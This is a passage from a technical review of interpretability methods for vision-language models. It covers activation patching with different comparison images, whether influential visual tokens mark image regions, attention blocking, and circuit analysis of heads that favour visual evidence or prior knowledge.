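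The comparison with the text-only model has a similar problem, because the questions given to that model name their subject, while LLaVA's refer to "this building". Processing a name could take more layers than processing a generic phrase, with or without an image.

Basu and colleagues also tested their finding by changing the weights of a single early MLP to correct about 450 wrong answers. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82. Edits to early layers worked best, but edits to middle and late layers also had some success. The result shows that an early layer is a good place to insert a correction, but not that the model originally retrieved the fact there.

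### Matched photographs

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) changes the image while keeping the question the same. Its method, NOTICE, pairs photographs whose labels differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The pairs come from three datasets. The first covers subjects, actions and objects, the second covers the states of objects (a modern or an ancient building), and the third covers facial expressions. Each question offers two answers, for example "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" For BLIP, the researchers used 500 correctly answered examples per dataset. This excluded most of the first dataset, where BLIP gave exactly the right answer only 16% of the time.

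The experiments restored the outputs of one layer at one position in the question and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. With matched photographs as the comparison input, restoring the MLPs in BLIP's middle layers had clear effects. With noise, only the last layers had clear effects, as in the earlier BLIP study by Palit and colleagues. LLaVA showed a similar contrast. The questions and the restored components were the same in both conditions, so the type of corruption must have caused the difference.

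The contrast may arise because BLIP's later layers still take input from the corrupted image. A goat only adds evidence for "goat", but noise may disrupt those layers' normal processing. LLaVA's later layers can also still take input from the corrupted visual tokens.

Golovanevsky and colleagues regard the matched pairs as more reliable, partly because earlier research found that middle layers are important. That argument is somewhat circular, since some of that research itself relied on noise. A better argument for matched pairs is that both inputs are ordinary photographs. But the photographs also differ in pose, light and background, and a patch carries all of these differences. Golovanevsky and colleagues expect vision encoders to be robust to small changes of context, citing work on image classifiers.

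Changing the text, by replacing both answer options with wrong ones from another example, moved the MLP effects toward earlier layers. This makes it more likely that Basu and colleagues found effects in early layers because they changed words. Which attention heads mattered also depended on the input changed. In BLIP, one cross-attention head mattered consistently only when the picture changed, one only when the text changed, and one in both cases.

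Stable Diffusion, an image generator, repainted part of the original photograph so that the two pictures would match more closely. The layer patterns closely resembled those from real pairs. However, some edits were poor, and the generator could add unwanted details such as extra fingers.

### Editing objects, attributes and relations

In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) used generated image edits to separate three kinds of visual information. They selected 12,647 yes/no questions from GQA, a large set of questions about photographs. Of these, 2,800 were about colour or material, 4,902 about whether an object is present, and 4,945 about positions or actions. GPT-4o rewrote each question with one detail changed, such as "metal" for "wood" in a question about a chair. One program outlined the relevant region of the photograph, and another repainted that region to match the new question.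 LLaVA-1.5 7B and InstructBLIP 7B then answered the original question about both the original and the edited photograph.

Wang and colleagues inspected the edits and discarded about 10% that had failed or had changed something outside the intended region. They also kept only cases in which the model answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it. This ensures that each edit affected the model's answer, but it also limits the results to questions on which the model responded to the change. Hasić and colleagues use similarly selected edits in Counterfactual Modality Attribution.

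In both LLaVA and InstructBLIP, information about objects reached the text in roughly layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations in layers 9 to 15. At the last token, attention had its strongest effect in layer 16 of LLaVA and layer 13 of InstructBLIP. MLPs had their strongest effect later, in layer 18 of LLaVA and layer 23 of InstructBLIP.

The order of objects before attributes may partly reflect differences between the questions. Answering "Is there a dog?" requires finding one thing, whereas answering "Is the shirt blue?" requires finding the shirt and then its colour. The edits also differ in size. Turning a dog into a cat changes shape, texture and often colour, while turning "riding the horse" into "feeding the horse" requires moving a person. A cleaner test would ask about the presence and colour of the same object, using edits of similar size.

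Wang and colleagues checked how much their edits disturbed the rest of the picture by comparing the LLaVA encoder's image vectors for each original and its altered version. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

| Change to the picture | Colour questions | Indoor-object questions | Action questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| local edit | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| weakest Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
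| strongest Gaussian noise | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| masking | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| redrawing the whole picture | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The local edits do best, but weak noise comes close. High similarity isn't enough, since an edit that changed nothing would score 1. A good comparison input must change the answer while preserving everything the question isn't about.

A generative editor can alter pixels outside the intended region, and pasting only the edited region into the original picture removes these stray changes. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did this for 60 image pairs, with edits such as turning a traffic light red or adding a crack to a helmet. They slightly softened the border of the pasted region and kept everything outside it identical to the original. In each of the three models they tested, the answer reached the last token at the same layer whether they used the generated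 edits or the pasted ones. The stray changes hadn't affected that result, though they could matter when an edit is less well confined.

Even an edit confined to one region of the image affects visual tokens outside that region, because the vision encoder spreads part of the evidence to them. In the layers before the answer reached the last token, restoring the edited region's visual tokens recovered 34% to 57% of the effect on average, while restoring all the other visual tokens recovered 30% to 42%.

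### When noise does give results

Li and colleagues obtained clear middle-layer effects with noise on the pixels, and two later studies compared noise with other inputs more directly. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues added noise to all the visual tokens of the unsafe images in their pairs, with a standard deviation three times that of the tokens' own values. They tested the 66 cases in which a model had judged both images of a pair correctly, with three noise samples each. The noise changed the judgement in at least one run in only 28 cases. Its median effect on the logit difference was 2.7 to 5.6, depending on the model, compared with 7.1 to 17.4 for switching to the safe image.

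When the noise did change the judgement, tracing with it gave almost the same location. The table shows the first layer at which restoring the last token's state recovered more than half of the effect.

| Model | Number of layers | Safe image as comparison | Noise as comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 64 | 44 | 45 |
| InternVL3 8B | 28 | 18 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 26 | 24 |

Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, compared three kinds of image damage (blur, noise and low light) in seven models. They set the severity separately for each model and kind of damage, aiming to lower accuracy by about 15 percentage points. They then restored the states of all the visual tokens in one layer at a time and found the depth at which this began to repair fewer than half of the repairable answers. Within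 each model, that depth differed between the three kinds of damage by at most 1.44 layers on MMBench, a general benchmark of image questions, and at most 1.10 on GQA.

Bhutani and colleagues copied visual-token states from a grey image into the clean run and found the layer from which at least half of the image-dependent answers survived. They used this layer, adjusted for its average offset from the repair depth, to predict the repair depth of a held-out model, with an average error of 1.53 layers. Assuming the same relative depth for every model gave an error of 3.65 layers.

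Two comparison inputs can point to the same image locations but give different estimates of how much those locations matter. In *Where To Look?* (2026), the largest causal contribution among the top-ranked visual tokens in a Qwen 2.5 model averaged 0.54 with the kind of noise used to train image generators and 0.80 with blur. For DeepSeek-VL, the averages were 0.39 with noise and 0.44 with blur.

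### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in much more than their comparison inputs.

| Study | Comparison input | What the experimenters restored | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | noise on visual tokens and question words | MLP or attention outputs, up to ten layers | no recovery |
| Basu and colleagues | changed words | MLP or attention outputs, often one to three layers | early layers |
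| Golovanevsky and colleagues | noise on image vectors | outputs of one layer at one text position | last layers |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | matched photographs | outputs of one layer at one text position | middle layers |
| Wang and colleagues | local edits | attention or MLP outputs | early to middle layers for visual content |
| Li and colleagues | noise on pixels | one layer's component for a group of tokens | middle layers for attention at the last token |
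| Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues | noise on visual tokens | whole state at the last token | recovery from 50% to 70% of depth onward |
| Bhutani and colleagues | noise, blur or low light | whole states of all visual tokens | repair until 31% to 55% of depth on MMBench |

Noise can cause problems if it is too weak or too strong. Weak noise leaves too small a gap between the clean and noisy results to divide by, as in many of Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' runs. Strong noise may cause damage that restoring one component can't repair. Bhutani and colleagues avoided much of this problem by adjusting the severity of the damage and studying only answers that it had changed from right to wrong.

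The size of the restored unit probably explains more of the disagreement. Basu and colleagues restored MLP outputs at one position, which left hundreds of visual tokens noisy. Bhutani and colleagues repaired 92% to 100% of the repairable answers in the first layer they tested by restoring the whole states of all the visual tokens. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also added noise to the visual tokens and still saw recovery, so that kind of noise doesn't always prevent it. But no study has varied these factors one at a time on the questions that Basu and colleagues used.

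Restoring several layers together can also have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In Zhang and Nanda's tests, restoring three, five or ten MLP layers at once gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums for single layers. The restored layers may do something together that none can do alone, or they may block corrupted information from entering between them.

Studies seem to conflict over "early" and "middle" layers partly because they compare different token positions. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, Bhutani and colleagues found that restoring the visual tokens stopped working around layer 10, where restoring the text tokens became effective instead. Vankadaru and DuTell found that the effect of the answer position overtook that of the visual tokens around layer 18 or 19, but they compared the visual tokens with that position alone. Both results are consistent with visual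 information reaching the question first and the last token later.

The task can matter more than the type of image damage. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, repair stopped working around layer 26 on MMBench and around layer 22 on GQA. Switching between blur, noise and low light changed this depth less. In the other six models, the depth was similar on both benchmarks.

The output measure can also change which positions seem important. In Zhang and Nanda's tests with replaced subjects, the last token of a name had 4.33 times the total effect of its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. Probability can also hide components that make the right answer less likely. If corruption has already lowered the answer's probability to 3%, such a component can lower it by at most another 3 percentage points, whereas the logit difference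 has no lower limit. For whole states at the last token, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that the choice of measure moved their boundary by at most one layer.

### What a study has to state

A claim such as "layer 12 carries the colour" can't be interpreted without knowing the comparison behind it. Researchers could instead report that, after they recoloured the banana in a photograph from blue to yellow, restoring the layer 12 states of all the visual tokens recovered 60% of the logit difference between "blue" and "yellow". They should also give the number of photographs and say whether they restored clean states or inserted corrupted ones. If they used noise or blur, they should give its strength and say whether they applied it to the pixels or the visual tokens.

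The study should also report how often the change of input altered the answer, how large the gap was, and which cases the experimenters discarded. Otherwise a high average recovery could come from the few photographs on which the corruption worked. A claim about colour in general needs a second comparison input, such as a green banana, and a control that changes something else by a similar amount.

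Negative results need a further check, because a software error that stops a patch from taking effect also produces a recovery of zero. In the checks used by Bhutani and colleagues, setting each tested location to zero had to change at least one answer, and restoring the full clean state at the first location had to return the clean answer.

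## Whether an important visual token marks an important place in the image

Researchers often show patching scores as a heat map, with each visual token's score drawn over the patch the token came from. If the brightest spot lies on a woman's blue shirt, it is natural to conclude that the model used the shirt. The argument has three steps:

1. Restoring this token's state changes the output.
2. The token came from this patch of the image.
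3. So the model used what is in this patch.

The third statement does not follow from the first two, because it also requires that the token's state, at the layer where the experimenter restored it, mainly represents its own patch. A token over the sky may score highly because the vision encoder has passed it information about the shirt.

### Mixing and pooling

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows one object's token carrying information about another object in a vision transformer trained to count objects. The model answered 2 for an image of a small square and a rectangle, and 1 for an image of only the square. Replacing the square's state in the two-object run with its state from the one-object run changed the answer from 2 to 1 in the middle layers. The square is the same in both images, so its token must have contained information about whether the rectangle was there.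 Putting the rectangle's state from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2 only in early layers. A heat map from the middle layers would therefore highlight the square, although the two images differ only in the rectangle.

Pooling makes the map coarser as well. Each of Gemma 3's visual tokens pools 16 patches, so its score can't show which of them mattered. InternVL-3.5 merges each block of four tokens into one. It also processes the picture twice, as detailed tiles and as a small overview, so the same object has two sets of tokens. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) replaced an object's tokens with an average token and asked the model to list the objects in the picture. Its accuracy fell by 9.5 percentage points when they replaced only the overview tokens, by 6.6 when they replaced only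 the tile tokens, and by 50.1 when they replaced both. A map that tests one token at a time would make both copies look unimportant.

### Tracing single tokens

*Where To Look?* directly tests whether influential tokens lie on the object that a text describes. It begins with CLIP and phrases such as "the lady with the blue shirt". The researchers added Gaussian noise to the image, restored one token in one layer of the vision encoder, and computed the recovery score for image-text similarity. They then compared each score with the overlap (shared area divided by combined area) between the token's patch and a box around the described object.

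Across 100 samples, the correlation between recovery score and overlap was 0.062. It rose slightly in later layers but stayed weak. In one example, a token with a recovery score of 0.718 had an overlap of only 0.049, and several other highly ranked tokens lay entirely outside the box. The experimenters repeated the test on six larger models, using blur and the kind of noise that diffusion models use:

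| Model | Correlation with diffusion noise | Correlation with blur | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.053 | 0.052 | 10 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.091 | 0.029 | 10 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.042 | −0.022 | 10 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 10 |
| InternVL | 0.040 | 0.012 | 6 |
| SmolVLM | 0.001 | −0.002 | 1 |

The paper concludes that a token can be causally important without being localised to the region the query is about. That is probably true, but these correlations are weak evidence for it.

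The overlap measure is misleading for small patches. A patch wholly inside a box the size of 20 patches has an overlap of 1/20, or 0.05, so the token with an overlap of 0.049 could have been entirely on the target. The share of the patch inside the box would be a better measure, because it is 1 for every patch wholly inside it.

The correlation can also be low when localisation is perfect. Suppose an image has 256 patches, the box covers 20 of them, and a single patch inside the box produces the whole effect. The correlation is then only 0.22, because the other 19 patches in the box have no effect. Pooling images with different box sizes can lower it too. If the effect is spread evenly over the patches in the box and is zero elsewhere, the correlation within one image is 1. But if two such images have the same total effect and boxes of 10 and 100 patches, their pooled correlation is 0.53.

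Another result in the paper suggests some localisation. The paper compares the tokens with the highest recovery scores to those with the greatest overlap, apparently using lists of about ten tokens each. In LLaVA-1.5, the two lists shared an average of 2.0 tokens with diffusion noise and 1.8 with blur, while two random lists of ten from its 576 tokens would share 0.17. In InternVL, however, the lists shared fewer than 0.1.

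The samples are also a weakness, because the paper doesn't give the number of images for the larger models. Its repeated runs show how much the results vary with the random seed, but not how much they vary with the choice of images. For SmolVLM with blur, even the largest reported effect was −0.49, so restoring the token moved the score in the wrong direction.

Restoring one token at a time can also miss evidence that is spread over several. If the model needs five patches to recognise the shirt, restoring any one of them may recover nothing while the other four are still noisy. A high score also doesn't measure the effect of one token alone. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect measured by activation patching includes interactions as well as the effect through the patched component.

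### Evidence that object information stays near the object

Experiments that remove tokens suggest a more local effect. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, studied photographs with a small object that covered about 2% to 4% of the image. They kept only images in which LLaVA identified the object before, but not after, they masked its pixels with noise. Then, using the unmasked images, they replaced selected visual tokens with an average token before the language model. The table shows how many of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers became wrong.

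| Tokens replaced | Average number | Descriptions | Yes/no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the object's own | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| the object's and one ring around it | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| the object's and two rings | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| highest gradient-based scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the information was evidently in the tokens on the object or right next to it. Masking the object's pixels had stopped the model from identifying it in all of these images, but replacing the object's tokens did so in only a third of the descriptions. In many cases, the encoder had probably copied enough information to the neighbouring tokens for the model to identify the object. Choosing tokens by gradient-based ranking worked less well than choosing those on and around the object, even when the ranking was allowed more tokens.

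Neo and colleagues describe a set of 4,318 images, but nearly all the LLaVA-1.5 percentages for descriptions and yes/no questions are whole multiples of 1/39, which suggests that they are based on about 39 images. The results for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, fit a sample of several hundred yes/no questions and show the same pattern more strongly. Replacing the object's tokens and one ring of tokens around them made 86% of LLaVA-Phi's yes/no answers wrong.

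Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated the test on 2,248 objects, using an image generator to paint out each object to check that the model relied on it. When they replaced the object's tokens, LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy in naming objects fell from 58.1% to 19.4%. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it only to 56.6%. Neighbouring tokens mattered less than in Neo and colleagues' test, perhaps because these objects were larger, covering about 8% of the tokens.

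LLaVA-1.5 7B seems to name objects using what the visual tokens contain, not their position. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the visual tokens, the model's accuracy in naming objects rose slightly, to 62.4%, but its accuracy in drawing a box around an object fell from 35.3% to 1.9%.

Information about how objects are arranged is less tied to their own tokens. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL 7B to say where one object was relative to another and to draw a box around each. Replacing the first object's tokens with average tokens lowered the accuracy of its box from 84.5% to 19.6%, but lowered accuracy on the relation only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Also replacing the ring of tokens around the object lowered accuracy on the relation to 89.7%, while replacing the same number of random tokens left it at 94.5%. The surrounding tokens may hold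 information about the layout, but the model could also have inferred the answer from the other object's position or from the visible gap that the average tokens left in place of the first object.

### Background tokens that store global information

Some tokens contain very little information about their own patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that about 2.4% of the output tokens in DINOv2, a large vision transformer, had an unusually high norm (the length of the vector). These tokens appeared mostly in uniform background areas. A simple classifier could identify an ordinary token's position 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's position only 22.8% of the time. Yet a classifier could identify the type of aircraft in a picture from a single high-norm token 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues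 conclude that the model reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. By moving those neurons' activations, they could make the tokens appear at any patch they chose. They could also move the activations into an extra token outside the image without reducing accuracy. Setting the neurons to zero instead lowered accuracy by about 20%. The model therefore needs these activations, but not at any particular place in the image, so a bright spot on the sky could just as well have appeared elsewhere.

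In Darcet and colleagues' tests, training a model with extra tokens, called registers, removed the high-norm tokens. But *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) warns that registers may not be enough in larger models.

LLaVA doesn't seem to need the high-norm tokens to name objects. Neo and colleagues found that replacing them spoiled at most 5% of LLaVA-1.5's answers, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues found no loss in naming. These findings are compatible with the results for CLIP, because CLIP's score comes from a separate summary token that attends strongly to high-norm tokens, while LLaVA passes the patch tokens to its language model. The tests also differ. Replacing a token tests whether it is necessary, while restoring it in a noisy image tests whether it is sufficient, and a background token can be sufficient without being necessary. Measuring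 the norms of the influential tokens that *Where To Look?* found outside the target could test this explanation.

### Scoring regions from internal states

*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) changes three parts of the procedure to try to make region scores more reliable. Its method, CAAP, runs the model on the original image and on a blank image. For each patch, it inserts the original states of that patch and its eight neighbours into the blank run, in every layer from the first to about two thirds of the way through the network. It takes the resulting score for the correct class as the patch's importance.

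Using nine tokens helps handle spread-out evidence, and patching single tokens gave the worst results in their comparison. Stopping at two thirds is meant to limit mixing, because tokens on an object attend mostly to other tokens on the same object in the middle layers but attend more to the background in later layers. The inserted states also come from the full image, so they keep context that a patch of pixels on a blank background would lose.

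Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with showing or removing the same three-by-three regions in the pixels. All figures are percentages.

| Encoder and method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP: CAAP | 34.4 | 75.9 | 74.2 |
| CLIP: showing one region | 43.9 | 75.3 | 59.4 |
| CLIP: removing one region | 60.4 | 72.4 | 58.6 |
| DINOv2: CAAP | 43.1 | 80.1 | 41.4 |
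| DINOv2: showing one region | 49.8 | 79.4 | 52.3 |
| DINOv2: removing one region | 59.8 | 80.2 | 45.3 |

In the deletion test, removing the pixels under CAAP's top tokens quickly reduces the model's score, which is good evidence for the rankings. The lower pointing-game result on DINOv2 might come from background tokens that store global information, but Izadi and colleagues didn't test this. CAAP limits mixing between tokens but doesn't undo it, because the states it inserts have already been through many layers of attention.

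They tested image classifiers and left text-generating models for later work. In Gemma 3, a three-by-three neighbourhood of pooled tokens would cover a square 168 pixels wide, or 144 of the original patches.

### When the pixels have to change

Whether a heat map needs a further test depends on how the two runs differ. If the two images differ only in the shirt's colour, any effect of patching must come from the shirt, whichever token carries it. This is why Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues could trace a local edit even through tokens outside the edited region. If the comparison image is noisy, blurred or blank, as in *Where To Look?* and CAAP, the two runs differ everywhere. Testing a claim about a particular region then requires changing only that region's pixels.

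Suppose a token over the sky has a high recovery score for "the lady with the blue shirt". One test is to blur that patch of sky and see whether the similarity score falls. Another is to recolour the shirt red, run the model on the edited image, and restore the sky token from that run instead of the original one.

| Blurring the sky patch | Restoring the token from the red-shirt image | Likely explanation |
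|---|---|---|
| lowers the score | recovers as much as before | the patch itself matters |
| has no effect | recovers less than before | the token stores information about the shirt |
| lowers the score | recovers less than before | both contribute |
| has no effect | recovers as much as before | other patches repeat the evidence, or the token stores something else |

If the same evidence appears in several places, blurring only one patch may not change the answer, just as covering one of two stop signs changed nothing. Experimenters should therefore also blur larger parts of the sky. These tests aren't needed for a claim about the path information takes inside the model, such as that the answer depends on visual tokens in layer 12, because that claim isn't about where in the image the information came from.

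## Finding the attention heads and circuits that carry the decision

Researchers intervene on single attention heads and MLPs, or on the connections between tokens, to find which parts of the model pass evidence on or turn it into an answer. Restoring visual tokens shows only where the evidence is at a given layer.

### Patching or removing one component

Patching a hidden state transfers everything that earlier layers have added to it, while patching a head transfers only what that head adds in its own layer. Suppose the logit difference between "blue" and "yellow" is 4 for the blue banana and −6 for the yellow one. If copying one head's output from the blue run into the yellow run raises the difference from −6 to −5, the head's recovery score is 0.1.

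Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, patched every head in three models this way. They used pairs of pictures in which two objects had swapped places and asked the same question about both pictures, such as whether one object was to the left or right of the other. The highest score was 1.0 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.32 in Ministral 3 3B and 0.26 in InternVL3.5 4B, whose language models have 272, 832 and 1,152 heads respectively. Every head in the vision encoders scored about zero. All the visual evidence passes through the encoder, so it is probably spread across many encoder heads, with no single head carrying enough to change the answer.

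Ablation removes a component's contribution, and the result depends on what replaces it. Setting a head's output to zero can create hidden states that never occur in an ordinary run. Replacing it with the head's average output keeps the head's usual contribution and removes only what varies from input to input. Replacing it with the head's output on a second input removes only what differs between the two inputs.

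Removing one head may change nothing because other heads do the same job, so experimenters remove groups of heads as well as single ones. They patch and ablate MLPs in the same way.

### Blocking attention between tokens

Attention blocking cuts the connection between chosen tokens. Before a head turns its attention scores into weights, the experimenter adds −∞ to the scores of the blocked positions. Their weights become zero, and the other weights grow so that the total is still 1. If a head at the last token puts 0.5 of its weight on the banana, 0.3 on the question and 0.2 on the last token itself, blocking the banana also doubles the other two weights, to 0.6 and 0.4.

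The blocking procedure of Osaka and colleagues leaves in place the visual tokens, the states computed before the block and the attention among text tokens. A last token that can't attend to the image may still get the colour from the question's tokens, if those tokens already encode it.

This can hide the route a model normally uses. When Salazar and colleagues blocked connections in all layers of Qwen3-VL 4B, accuracy on photographs changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

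| Blocked connection | Naming an object | Relation between two objects | Position in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| visual tokens to last token | +1.4 | −1.5 | +3.6 |
| visual tokens to text tokens | −2.7 | −34.9 | −18.3 |
| text tokens to last token | +2.1 | −1.5 | −1.6 |

Their patching experiments had shown that the last token normally gets an object's identity directly from the visual tokens. But blocking that connection didn't hurt performance, because the model could use the text tokens instead. The small losses in the bottom row may have a similar cause, since Salazar and colleagues didn't block the special tokens that mark the parts of the prompt, and information could have passed through those.

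Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that information for safety judgements travels in two steps, from the visual tokens to the text after the image, and then from that text to the last token. When they stopped the last token from attending to the visual tokens, at least 92% of the difference between the safe and the unsafe photograph remained. When they stopped the text after the image from attending to the visual tokens, only 24% to 56% remained. Stopping the last token from attending to that text, in the layers where the judgement reached the last token, left 32% to 73%. The second step relied heavily on a few heads. For pairs of requests that differed in one word, blocking 20 heads removed 33% to 59% of the difference, while blocking 20 random heads removed 2% to 9%.

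### Selecting and scoring a circuit

A circuit is a small set of components that together account for most of the model's behaviour on a task. To find one, researchers usually rank components by their individual effects, keep those at the top and test them as a group. The usual score is circuit faithfulness. If F is the logit difference and C is the proposed circuit, then

faithfulness(C) = [ F(only C intact) − F(nothing intact) ] / [ F(whole model) − F(nothing intact) ]

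"Nothing intact" means that the experimenter has ablated every component under study. In the banana example, the experimenter ablates components by giving them their values from the yellow banana. If the logit difference is 4 for the whole model, −6 with nothing intact, and 2 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (2 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.8. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.55 would leave the logit difference at −0.5, so the model would answer "yellow" even though the circuit accounts for more than half of the gap. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the components outside the circuit lower the logit difference.

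This tests whether the circuit is sufficient. Ablating the circuit while keeping everything else tests whether it is necessary. A score near 0 then means the behaviour depends on the circuit.

Stöhr and colleagues removed heads by replacing their outputs with average outputs. They started with the heads that had the highest recovery scores and counted how many they had to remove to leave less than 10% of the logit difference. The median was 1 head in Gemma, 7 in Ministral and 12 in InternVL, or at most about 1% of the heads. But keeping only a small set of top heads restored almost nothing, and faithfulness rose above 0.5 only when 71% to 100% of the heads were intact. The top heads are therefore more like a bottleneck than a self-contained mechanism, since they depend on computation throughout the model.

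Stöhr and colleagues did improve accuracy by amplifying the part of these heads' outputs that distinguished one answer from its opposite. Average accuracy on spatial relations rose by 7.9 percentage points in Gemma, 6.5 in Ministral and 1.4 in InternVL. Amplifying an equal number of random heads didn't reproduce the gains.

### The same task as an image and as text

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model uses the same components to do a task with images as with text, such as counting bananas in a picture and in a list of words. They compared the circuits in Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B on five tasks they built, each with an image version and a text version: counting objects, arithmetic, finding the colour of an object from its place in a scene, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging sentiment.

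One study treated each attention head or MLP neuron at a particular position as a separate component and ranked the components with attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of what activation patching would show. It then took the smallest top-ranked set with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, this set contained 7% of the components for the text versions and 15% for the image versions.

These circuits were sufficient, unlike the small sets of heads in the spatial study, but the two studies tested sufficiency differently. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the components outside the circuit with their values on another prompt for the same task, which preserves what the two prompts share. Stöhr and colleagues used one average for all image tokens and another for all text tokens, which erases differences between positions. A circuit of single neurons and position-specific heads may also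 include most of the model's heads, even if it contains only a small share of the model's components.

To compare two circuits, Nikankin and colleagues divided the number of components found in both by the number found in at least one, then adjusted for the overlap expected by chance. The adjusted overlap averaged 18%. (For two circuits of equal size, an unadjusted overlap of 18% means that each shares about 31% of its components with the other.) The overlap was almost zero at the positions of the image or list, 12% at the positions of the question, and 38% at the last token.

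Different components can still perform the same function. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by swapping parts between the circuits, such as putting the text circuit's question part into the image circuit. Faithfulness barely dropped when they swapped the question parts or the last-token parts, but it fell to the level of randomly chosen components when they swapped the parts that process the image or list. The models therefore seem to process images and lists differently but handle the question and produce the answer in similar ways.

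The states of visual tokens become more like those of the corresponding words, but mostly in later layers, after much of their information has moved to other tokens. Nikankin and colleagues therefore saved the visual tokens' states from a later layer and inserted them into an earlier layer in a second run. This raised accuracy on the image versions by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap to the text versions. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 for sentiment in Pixtral.

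The improvement supports the idea that these states develop too late, but its size is less certain because the figures are for the best of many combinations of layers, and choosing the best tends to overstate an effect. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues reinserted the states of the text versions, which helped less in about 79% of cases. But the models were already more accurate on those versions, so they had less room to improve.

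### Heads that make the model use its prior

Nikankin and colleagues changed the form of the evidence, whereas *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* keeps a recoloured image fixed and switches between asking what colour the object is "here" and what colour it "usually" is. The models answered the "usually" question correctly only 18% to 56% of the time. The analysis includes only images for which a model answered both questions correctly, which leaves 73 to 212 images per model.

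The experimenters patched components at the last token in both directions. Copying a component's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run tests whether it can make the model report the colour in the picture, and copying the other way tests whether it can make the model report the usual colour. A head counted as "promoting" if its output strongly shifted the answer towards that of the run it was copied from, and as "suppressing" if it shifted the answer the other way. The two types together made up 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads, mostly in the second half of the network.

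The experimenters then set all the promoting heads to zero at the last token. In the table, the figure before each slash is the share of "usually" answers that changed to the pictured colour, and the figure after it is the share of "here" answers that changed to the usual colour. The last column comes from a separate check in which they selected heads by changing the image and keeping the question fixed.

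| Model | Images | Promoting heads | Heads selected by changing the question | Heads selected by changing the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9% / 1.4% | 1.4% / 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4% / 2.4% | 0.5% / 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% / 7.5% | 3.8% / 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9% / 0.8% | 35.7% / 17.4% |
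| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7% / 1.7% | 25.7% / 1.8% |

Removing the promoting heads alone, which make up 1.6% to 3.8% of all heads, changed 68% to 96% of the answers based on prior knowledge but at most 7.5% of those based on the picture. The paper concludes that models answer from the picture by default and need a few heads to answer from prior knowledge instead.

The last column weakens that conclusion. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, removing the heads selected by changing the image had the opposite effect, changing more visual answers than prior-based ones. So part of the imbalance comes from how the experimenters selected the heads. Visual answers still seem harder to disrupt, since no set of heads changed more than 41% of them. The paper suggests varying the question and the image together to separate heads that respond to the wording from heads that resolve the conflict.

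Removing MLPs had a similarly lopsided but weaker effect, changing 11% to 74% of the "usually" answers. The effect of removing a single head also varied by model. In PaliGemma 3B, removing one head changed 58.7% of these answers. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, removing any single head changed at most 9.4%, and 85.5% of the answers that changed when the whole group was removed stayed the same no matter which single head was removed.

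Most of the selected heads seem to play one of two roles. "Routing" heads affect which information reaches the last token. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the selected heads put an average of 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention on the image for "here" than for "usually". In PaliGemma, the attention hardly changed, but the information the heads brought in did. "Writing" heads, found in late layers, add the answer directly. When the experimenters converted the difference between such a head's two outputs into word scores, the pictured colour was among the top 20 words in more than 80% of cases. For most other selected heads, the colour was almost never in the top 20, although removing the group changed the answer.

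### Why patching the last token works here

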